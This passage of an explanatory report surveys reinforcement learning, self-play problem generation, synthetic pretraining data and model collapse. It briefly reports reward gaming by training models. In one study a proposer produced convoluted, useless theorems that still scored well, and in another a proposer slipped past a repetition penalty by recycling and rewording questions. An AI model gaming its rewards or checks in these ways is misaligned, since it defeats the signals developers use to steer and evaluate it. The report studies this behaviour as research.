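| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |

Without examples, the Qwen model never produced a complete solution, so RL had nothing to reinforce. With a hundred examples, it occasionally succeeded, and RL built on those successes until the model solved many problems that it had previously failed 64 times in a row. Gemma only appears to be an exception. Qu found in the training records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once before RL began, which was enough for RL to build on.

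Other experiments fit this account. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the model had first seen two-part examples. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a number puzzle, and the models could then solve larger puzzles using arrangements of steps that had not come up in training. By contrast, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school-level problems that a model got right only after RL, and the base model solved every one of them within 64 attempts. Most of the early gain came from learning to lay out answers properly, though longer training modestly improved reasoning.

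When a model cannot solve a problem itself, a developer can also give it a solution from another source. In each round of training, Cai and colleagues tested what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, and then applied RL. After three rounds and a few dozen teacher solutions, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

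The evidence suggests that RL can build new combinations of skills, each of which can help the model solve harder problems, but that it stalls on problems the model never solves. Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models and short problems.

The distinction between ability and reliability also matters less as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that performs each step correctly 70% of the time completes the task about once in 1,250 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds two times in three. Even if RL taught it no new steps, the model can now do a job that it almost never finished before.

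### How much can a model learn from one verdict?

Even where RL works, it yields little information for the computing it uses. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates that each token of text gives the model about 3 bits of new information during most of pretraining. A "pass" or "fail" in RL gives at most one bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens to get it, or a million when it works as an agent on a long task. For the same amount of computing, RL on the longest tasks would then provide about a millionth as much information as pretraining.

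A pass-or-fail verdict provides a full bit of information only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it provides about 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost certain in advance. Problems that are much too easy or too hard for the model therefore make an already slow way of learning slower.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero got far less information from reinforcement learning than its base model got from pretraining. Its 5.3 million attempts gave it at most 5.3 million bits about whether its answers were correct, which is less than a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining text contained about 44 trillion bits. Yet during reinforcement learning, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This makes most sense if reinforcement learning was mainly directing abilities that pretraining had already built, since choosing between ways of working takes far less information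 than learning them.

Ord expects RL to greatly improve the skills it targets but few others. Earlier language models picked up abilities their developers had not planned, because their training text covered almost everything people write about. If Ord is right, a laboratory would need suitable exercises for each kind of work, and progress in mathematics would be little evidence of progress in nursing.

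He points out that his figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn. Much of the information in web text is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while the result of an attempt is nearly always relevant to the task. Partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt.

Returns can hold steady even when the yield is low. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computing as pretraining for the same gain, doubling the computing would still help as much as before. Returns would worsen if each verdict took more computing, which happens as tasks get longer. In a companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts that RL training needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more computing when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*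 (2026) objects that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

### Mathematics and algorithms in 2026

By late 2026 AI systems had gone well beyond school competitions. In October an internal version of Anthropic's Claude, with no human input, found the core of an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, can all be true at once. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, any method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a method whose exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of *n* as *n*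 grows, so no such *c* exists.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Less than two years earlier, DeepSeek had left proofs out of its training because it could not easily check them.

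These results show that an AI system can surpass the best human work in a field before its developer releases it. Users could not have supplied the answers, since nobody had them, and a computer can check a proof without human help. After training, the checker can also pick out a valid proof that the model finds only once in a thousand attempts, so in mathematics a high pass@*k* is valuable in itself. These results are consistent with Ord's argument, because he expects RL to push narrow skills past the human range.

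These results are not a clean test of whether models can improve without deployment. The models had learned from human text, which includes centuries of mathematics, and Alpöge guided much of the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. The full training data are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the models' ability came from RLVR, from pretraining or from records of people using earlier versions of Claude. To measure what deployment contributed, a laboratory would have to train two models that differed only in whether their training data included such records, and give both the same open problems.

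## Can a language model set its own problems and keep improving?

A language model that practises on checkable tasks needs a steady supply of problems of the right difficulty. Researchers have tried to get them from the model itself, using reinforcement learning to train it both to propose problems and to solve them. Early gains are often large, but many runs level off after a few rounds, and some leave the model worse than it was at the start.

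### Three kinds of problem from one program

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) built this loop around short Python programs. A program turns an input into an output, and hiding the program, the input or the output makes a problem. For example, a program that reverses a list and then drops the first item turns [3, 5, 8] into [5, 3].

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
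- In abduction, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Both [3, 5, 8] and [3, 5, 1] are correct here, because both produce [5, 3].
- In induction, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program. The program must also work on pairs that the solver has not seen.

Python computes the answers, so the proposer can set problems it can't solve. A computer runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if it crashes, returns nothing or gives a different output the second time. The researchers started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They then gave the proposer a few of its own earlier problems and an instruction to write something different.

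The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does over several attempts. If the solver succeeds in a share *s* of them, the proposer receives

1 − *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1, and 0 if *s* is exactly 0 or 1

A problem that the solver solves once in eight attempts therefore scores 0.875, and one that it solves four times scores 0.5. Impossible and trivial problems score zero, because the solver cannot learn from them.

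The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's open Qwen family. The model's average score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests. On both subjects combined, it beat the best comparable model trained on human-written problems by 1.8 percentage points. The gain in mathematics is surprising because the model had practised only on Python programs. Models trained on human-written coding problems had improved at mathematics by an average of 0.65 points.

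Human-written problems still had advantages. The best model trained on human-written mathematics problems averaged 45.8% in mathematics, well above the self-play model. With a weaker starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, self-play added 3.2 points overall and human-written problems added 4.5. Self-play seems to help most when the model is already capable. Among the coding models, the gain grew from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion, and only the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps. Most self-play experiments use small models, so they may understate what the method could do for a leading model.

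### Planting bugs in real software

A person who could only type programs into Python would learn a lot about Python, but little about the software that people have built with it. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, use this thought experiment to argue that self-play should take place inside real projects. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

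The model receives a working copy of a project, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. As the proposer, it explores the code, finds out how to test it and plants a bug. It then weakens the tests so they no longer detect the bug. In the web shop's code, for example, it might remove the leap-year rule and the test that covers it. The solver receives the damaged code and the removed test, which describes what the code should do.

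A program checks every bug before the solver sees it. The tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail once the bug is in place, and the weakened tests must hide some of those failures. The program also repairs each damaged file separately. If no failing test then passes, the change to that file was padding, and the program rejects the bug. To prevent cheating, the researchers delete the project's history, where the solver could look up the original code, and they restore the test files before scoring a repair.

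When the researchers only asked for bugs, the proposer made superficial one-line changes that taught the solver little. They got better results by telling the proposer to remove whole pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. They also turned the solver's failed repairs into new problems, where it has to deal with both its own mistake and the original bug.

Wei and colleagues found that self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of tasks from real software projects. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher than a version that practised in the same projects with human-written or human-selected bug descriptions and tests. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, which the self-play model had never practised on, so it had learned more than the format of its own exercises. A model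 that trained only on bugs saved from earlier rounds did worse than one that kept getting new bugs.

### Doing the task before setting it

Inside an application, a proposer may set tasks that are impossible, such as settling a shared holiday bill that does not exist. In Explorer-Zero, Liu and colleagues have the proposer use the application first. It explores, proposes a task and carries it out, saving the application's state after each useful step and at the end. A program then resets the application, gives the solver a description of the task and compares the solver's changes with those recorded in the saved states. The task must be possible because the proposer has already done it, and nobody has to write a test.

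The saved steps also allow partial credit. By the end of training, about 22% of the solver's attempts earned nothing, compared with 39% when the researchers rewarded only finished tasks. The proposer earns small bonuses for including more steps and for using more kinds of action. The main part of its reward is 1 − |2*s* − 1|, which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The reward in Self-play SWE-RL is 1 − 1.8*s* for a bug that the solver sometimes repairs, −0.8 for a valid bug that it always or never repairs, and −1 for an invalid one. The three systems therefore value the same problem quite differently:

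| Solver's successes in eight attempts | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | Explorer-Zero, without bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |

Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL favour problems that the solver can barely manage. The solver may learn more from such problems, but it also wastes more attempts on them. If its true chance of solving a problem is one in eight, it will fail eight attempts in a row about a third of the time.

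Liu and colleagues tested Explorer-Zero on AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications that includes a payment service and a to-do list. A 30-billion-parameter model completed 25.15% of the tasks before training and 59.67% after self-play. Reinforcement learning on human-written tasks instead brought the same model to 62.65%, but the difference from self-play is about as large as the variation between repeated tests. The advantage of human-written tasks was clearer in a simulated household, where a smaller model reached 95.71% after training on human-written tasks and 85.07% after self-play. Combining the two methods worked best on AppWorld, where self-play followed by training on human-written tasks reached 69.20%.

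Letting the proposer explore accounts for much of the gain. The model reached only 29.46% when the proposer had to invent tasks from a description of AppWorld and the solver's most common result counted as the right answer. With exploration but no credit for intermediate steps, the model reached 45.83%.

Researchers sometimes say that methods like these use "zero data", meaning only that nobody wrote the training problems. All three systems began with a model pretrained on human text. Self-play SWE-RL also needed real projects and the tests their programmers had written. Explorer-Zero needed an application that somebody had built and filled with people, messages and payments. Its developers still avoided a lot of work, since AppWorld's data reportedly took five months of human effort to produce.

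### Difficult problems that teach nothing

A proposer can earn a high reward for a problem of the right difficulty even if solving it doesn't help with anything else. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) observed the effects of this by running self-play for much longer than earlier projects had. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems, mostly from school and undergraduate mathematics, to prove in the proof-checking language Lean. In each of about 200 rounds, the model made eight attempts at every theorem. For each theorem it had not yet proved, a proposer wrote a related but easier one for practice.

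When the proposer's reward depended only on the solver's success rate, its statements became long and convoluted. More than 80% of them eventually ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The extra practice did not help the solver prove more of the original theorems, even though Lean could check the proofs, the difficulty was right, and the proposer was producing more usable problems than before.

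Bailey and colleagues prevented this drift by adding a third role, the guide, which is a copy of the starting model that receives no further self-play training. The guide scores each statement on its relevance to the unproved theorem and its clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by a difficulty score, so a useless statement earns very little however well it matches the solver's ability. For one unproved theorem about the lengths of a figure's sides, the guided proposer wrote a version that assumed the sides were in order of length. This was a sensible step because a proof of the full theorem has to consider such cases separately.

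The guide changed the look of the statements more than it changed the results. The researchers fitted curves to the training records and estimated that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems with the guide and 65.5% without it. They treat differences below 1.1 points with caution, and this gain is only slightly larger, at 1.6 points. Basing the practice on unproved theorems mattered more. Training with a proposer that never saw those theorems and had no guide worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, whose estimated limit was about seven points below that of the full method. A proposer that saw the theorems but did not learn helped until the solver had mastered the kinds of statement the proposer could write.

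After generating 6.3 million outputs, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. This doesn't compare their general mathematical ability, because the small model had produced about 1,900 outputs for every theorem on the list and had trained on the proofs that worked. A more informative result is that self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. The easier, related statements gave the model a way to reach them.

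The solver can also cause a run to stall. With another common training method, the solver became so consistent that it proved a given statement either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning as well. The researchers avoided this by training the solver only on statements it proved in at most half of its attempts.

### When agreement takes the place of correct answers

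Lean and Python can check an answer, but many questions have no such checker. R-Zero (Chengsong Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the checker with a vote. The solver answers each question several times, and training treats its most common answer as correct. As Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-Diverse*, the proposer's reward is highest when half the solver's answers match the most common one, because this suggests the question is at the edge of the solver's ability. But an ambiguous question can also split the answers this way, so the proposer can get the full reward for a question with no right answer.

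Voting works if the solver's most common answer is usually right. If it is wrong, training reinforces the mistake. Suppose that a solver answers a question 16 times, and each answer earns a reward equal to the share of answers that match it:

| Answer | Times given | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | 8 | 0.50 |
| The right answer | 5 | 0.31 |
| Three different wrong answers | 1 each | 0.06 |

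The average reward is 0.36, so the right answer scores below average and training makes it less likely. The common mistake becomes more likely, which raises its reward further. If the solver eventually makes that mistake all 16 times, the average reward will rise from 0.36 to 1 while accuracy falls from 31% to zero.

Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) observed this kind of collapse in a 4-billion-parameter model that set itself Python programs and predicted their output. They varied how they rewarded the model for setting problems and for solving them, and whether a filter kept bad problems out of the training set. The filter accepted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number result. Before training, the model correctly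 predicted about 14% of the Python outputs and 53% of those in the small language.

| Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Filter | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Proposer's own answer | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
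| Proposer's own answer | True output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Proposer's own answer | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

With the filter, the model learned Python well under every reward tested, even when the solver was never told a correct answer. Without it, accuracy fell almost to zero under every reward. In the runs that rewarded agreement, the solver's answers matched one another almost perfectly within about 200 steps, and nearly all of them were wrong.

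The model also failed when its reward came from the true output, and the reason is less obvious. Pu and colleagues found that the unfiltered proposer wrote programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python lists the members of a set. The "true" answer to such a problem can change each time the program runs, so there is nothing to learn from it. This is a better explanation for why the model stopped improving than for why it lost abilities it already had. Results from the small language partly support it. That language does not allow ambiguous programs, and a solver trained there on true outputs stayed near its starting accuracy without any filter. The solver needs problems with one definite answer, which either a filter or the language itself can ensure.

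Small errors in the filter are hard to notice. When the researchers let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but its test score hardly changed. The score was still 65.1% when they let through 20%, but only 0.4% when they let through 40%. Even then, an average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level, so a developer looking only at that average would have missed the collapse.

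Other experiments confirm that agreement can be useful for a time. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes a method that starts with some labelled problems, then has the model label others based on how consistent its answers are. Agreement and accuracy rose together over three rounds. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) continued training under the same settings. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, but further rounds brought little improvement or made it worse.

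One possible remedy is to reward the model for varying its answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tests this on multiple-choice questions with ten options. When this reward had a weight of 0.14, the model settled on single answers in six of seven runs. At 0.18, its answers stayed varied in all seven. Such a sharp threshold makes the remedy difficult to tune, and varying the answers does not make the most common one correct.

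### How a proposer runs out of new problems

Good filtering prevented collapse in Pu and colleagues' experiment, but it didn't keep the model improving. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer contributed new problems. The solver then learned more slowly as it practised on old problems, and stopped learning after about 440 steps. By then, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems qualified for training. When the researchers let in 5% of the rejected programs after 150 steps of strict filtering, accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% under the strict filter.

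Developers penalise repetition to keep the problems varied, but a model can easily avoid a simple penalty while still repeating itself. R-Zero's penalty compares the wording of questions within one batch. Li and colleagues found that the penalty fell during training even as real repetition increased. The proposer reused questions from earlier rounds, which the penalty did not cover, and wrote questions that looked different but needed the same reasoning. For example, a puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits can be solved the same way as one about the wheels of different vehicles.

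Their system, R-Diverse, stores questions from all previous rounds. It translates each new question into a short program that would solve it, and compares the programs instead of the wording. The programs for the chicken and vehicle questions are almost identical. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way kept improving for five rounds and averaged 52.59% on seven mathematics tests, up from 42.58% before training. R-Zero reached 49.07% and typically stopped improving or got worse after three rounds.

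Five rounds may be too few to tell whether such a fix lasts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six methods for 15 rounds, and all six improved, levelled off and then declined. They examined R-Zero most closely, using eight solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems:

| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
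|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 42.99% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The model solved fewer problems even when it had eight attempts, and it could solve them in fewer ways, so it had not simply become more reliable at a narrower range of problems.

Wang and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training data. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how well it predicts the next round's. If *D*ₜ is the data from round *t* and ℓ is the small model's average prediction error per token, their measure is

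*C*ₜ = ℓ(*D*ₜ) − ℓ(*D*ₜ₋₁)

A value near zero means the new data look no less familiar than the old. In the R-Zero run, the measure reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six methods, the warning came one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping training once the measure had stayed low for two rounds raised average final accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, less than a percentage point below the result with the best possible stopping times. The measure helps detect when a run has exhausted its own material, but it doesn't provide new material.

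New data also have to be useful, since random text would be hard to predict but teach the model nothing. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore try to measure how much reusable structure a particular model can extract from its data. Very simple data contain little such structure, and data that are too hard look like noise to the model. In their small run modelled on Absolute Zero, the amount of extractable structure fluctuated sharply instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. They warn that the measure is new and that some of the structure it detects may not help with the task.

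A few results are more encouraging. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that sets itself problems about images was still improving after five rounds. But R-Zero peaked after four rounds in Wang and colleagues' experiment, so it would take a longer run to show that MM-Zero avoids the same decline.

### What the successful runs took from outside

The most successful systems all relied on a source outside the model that the model could not change by becoming more confident. Such a source determines which answers are right and provides material for new problems. Some systems have a strong source for one purpose and a weak one for the other.

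| System | Material for new problems | What determines success |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model's own programs | Running the program in Python |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Real software projects | The projects' tests |
| Explorer-Zero | A working application | A state that the proposer reached |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | Theorems that the model has not yet proved | The Lean proof checker |
| R-Zero | The model's own questions | The solver's most common answer |

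R-Zero uses nothing outside the model to check answers or supply material for new problems. Absolute Zero has a dependable check, but its material comes from what the model already knows about programming. A similar system by Pu and colleagues ran out of suitable problems even with a strict filter. In Self-Guided Self-Play, theorems gave the proposer targets for 200 rounds. The researchers also shaped its guide by reading the generated problems, looking for flaws and revising the guide's instructions to mark them down.

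*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model write planning and allocation problems, and conventional optimization software finds the best solution. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the proposer, which writes questions, and the solver, which answers them, both use a search tool, so the questions can draw on facts not stored in the model.

A modest amount of human material can make the problems a model sets much more varied. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests under various conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The most varied set written without examples scored 12.0, compared with 29.1 when the prompts drew on a full collection of 175 human-written examples. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses this idea in training, by showing the proposer a few human examples and keeping problems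 of middling difficulty. Wang and colleagues added outside problems after self-play had stalled, which raised their model's mathematics score by a further 2.12 points. For a given number of problems, the gain was largest when they chose ones that resembled the model's failures and were still unfamiliar to it.

A laboratory can obtain all of these anchors without releasing its model. Python and Lean can check an unlimited number of answers with little effort, but the proposer cannot learn from them what software people need or which theorems matter. Real projects contain some of that information, because programmers often write a test or change the code after a user reports a fault. When Self-play SWE-RL undoes an old change and has the solver restore it, the model may be learning from experience that other people gained by deploying software.

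## Can a model learn anything new from data it made itself?

The self-play systems that kept improving longest drew on something outside the model, such as a proof checker or software that other people had written. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, gives a general reason to expect this. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *X* the data that somebody has collected about it, and *Y* anything produced from *X* alone. A theorem called the data-processing inequality then guarantees that

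*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*)

where *I* measures how far knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In plain words, processing data cannot add information about the world the data came from. A summary of a witness statement can't reveal more about the crime than the statement did. If nothing a model has read depends on how the web shop's warehouse behaves before Christmas, the model could write ten million pages about warehouses and still only guess.

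The objection is decisive for facts of that kind, but it doesn't rule out all learning from self-made data. AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules and its own games.

### What computation adds

AlphaZero's trained network stores megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of the pieces. Yet the program that trains it is short, even with the rules of chess included, and by the usual measures its output contains hardly more information than the program itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this puzzle arises because those measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out every consequence of the rules at once and would gain nothing from watching AlphaZero play. A real learner can't do that, so it can still learn from the games. Similarly, anyone who can multiply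 has all the information needed to find the two prime factors of a 300-digit number, but would still learn something from being told them.

Their own measure, epiplexity, takes the limit on computing into account. Consider every program *P* that can assign probabilities to the data *X* within a time limit *T*, and pick the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. Epiplexity is the length of the program that minimizes the sum of the two. It measures the structure that a learner with that much computing power could extract, and the remaining bits look random to that learner. A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives each side a probability of one half predicts them as well as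 any other. A million alternating zeros and ones have little epiplexity and also need few further bits. Records of strong chess games should have a lot of epiplexity, since a program that predicts the moves well has to encode a lot about how chess is played.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each on or off, changes step by step. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its two neighbours. They ran 64 cells for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

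| Rule | Behaviour | Apparent randomness | Structure the model can learn | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats regularly | Low | Low | Soon predicts perfectly |
| 30 | Chaotic | High | Almost none | Makes no progress |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Medium | High | Keeps improving with more computing |

The three rules are almost equally simple and take the same amount of computing power to run, so using that much computing power to generate data can produce a lot of learnable structure or none.

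A model can learn skills that the process generating its data did not use. Finzi and colleagues take an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a reader trying to predict the culprit has to reason from the clues. In their experiment, a program generated sequences of symbols from a table of probabilities, and the researchers hid part of the table from the model. The model learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program never needed to do because it had the whole table.

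Epiplexity does not measure usefulness, because a model could learn a lot from rule 54 and never need it. The inequality still holds for facts about the world.

### Where the information in synthetic text comes from

Most synthetic text for pretraining starts from human text. A model takes a web page and rewrites it, for example as a list of questions and answers, a step-by-step tutorial or a mathematics problem with a worked solution. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text while preparing the training data for Arcee's Trinity models, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens in all. The facts in a rephrased page come mainly from the original, though the rewriting model may add some of its own knowledge or mistakes.

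Distillation, which trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, does not help a developer whose model is already the best. It also passes on some things better than others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small models trained this way tend to invent facts and often fail on rare knowledge.

Keeping only the solutions that pass a check adds information. If one attempt in a hundred passes, the check narrows the model's possible outputs by a factor of 100, which adds about 6.6 bits. The kind of information depends on the checker. A proof checker's verdict follows from fixed rules, although the model could not reliably work it out alone. A customer's confirmation that a parcel came on the promised day adds a new fact about the world.

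### How mixtures of human and synthetic text compare

Rephrased text helps considerably when developers combine it with ordinary text, even though rephrasing adds hardly any facts and so seems the least promising of these methods. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models trained only on rephrased pages learned no faster than models trained on web text. Models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster when the supply of data was large. Models trained only on "textbooks" that a model had written from keywords or outlines did notably worse than models trained on web text. The textbooks eventually helped when they made up one-third of the mixture, but not when they made up two-thirds.

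In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared formats for the rewritten page. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Training on the best collection of web text alone gave an average score of 13.77.

| Format of the rewritten pages | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
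|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Web text mainly restored common sense, such as judging which of two ways to do a household task would work. The rewritten pages were better for factual knowledge and reading comprehension.

Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found that it was between 60% and 80%. The difference is probably partly due to what they measured. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text that people wrote, and training on web pages naturally helps with that. Niklaus and colleagues measured how well a model answers test questions, and they acknowledge that structured formats may help partly because they resemble the tests.

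The rewriting model need not be powerful. Niklaus and colleagues found that a generator with 1 billion parameters produced better mathematics problems for training than one with 27 billion, and Kang and colleagues saw no reliable gain from generators larger than about 8 billion. This suggests that the trained models were not mainly absorbing the generator's extra knowledge. Variety in the output mattered more. Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 outputs from each of two small generators. One always followed the instructions, but 115 of its outputs began with identical text. The other finished only 68% of its solutions but hardly ever repeated an opening, and its output made better training data.

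In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how much human-written text rephrasing can replace. They limited the web text to 200 million tokens, put no limit on training, and had a larger, separate model rewrite every document 32 times. This worked as well as having 1.48 times as much web text, and further rewriting seemed unlikely to help much. By their figures for document length, about 3.7 billion synthetic tokens had the same effect as 96 million new tokens of web text. A better method, which cut each document into pieces and inserted explanations of how each part leads to the next, raised the multiple to 1.80 and showed less sign of levelling off. Rewriting therefore lets a model learn more from existing text, but at these rates it is a poor substitute for new text.

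### Model collapse

Models get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) named this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained successive versions of OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, on their predecessors' text. Small errors accumulated, and the text lost its variety and eventually turned into gibberish, according to Science News' *Here’s why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*.

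Sampling alone can cause part of this. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the successor can't learn about the disease, and neither can later models in the chain. Common material survives because every sample contains some of it.

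The experiment assumed that developers throw the original data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with and without that assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), training models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose steadily when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept the originals and added each new batch. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping a fixed set of originals was enough to prevent the rise even though no human had written them.

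The mathematics of a simpler model, which fits straight-line relationships, explains the difference. Every generation adds some random error. If new data replace old, each generation contributes the full amount. If a growing collection replaces the old data but is entirely synthetic, generation *i* contributes 1/*i* of it. If the original data stay and everything accumulates, it contributes only 1/*i*², because the new batch is a small part of the pile and the rest pulls the model back. Taking the first model's error as 1, the sums come to:

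| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with ever more synthetic data | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

If all the data is kept, the total never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. But in the team's experiments with image models, keeping the real data only slowed the deterioration, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

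Theorists still disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable when synthetic data replace all real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a higher requirement for real data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small fraction of synthetic data does harm that persists as datasets grow.

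The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and counted eight definitions. Some researchers use the term for any loss compared with training on real data alone, and others only for error that grows without limit. When the error of one image model doubled over five generations and then levelled off, one team reported a collapse and another saw evidence that collapse had been avoided. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions unrealistic because leading developers keep their old data, add to it and filter it, but they take the loss of rare material seriously.

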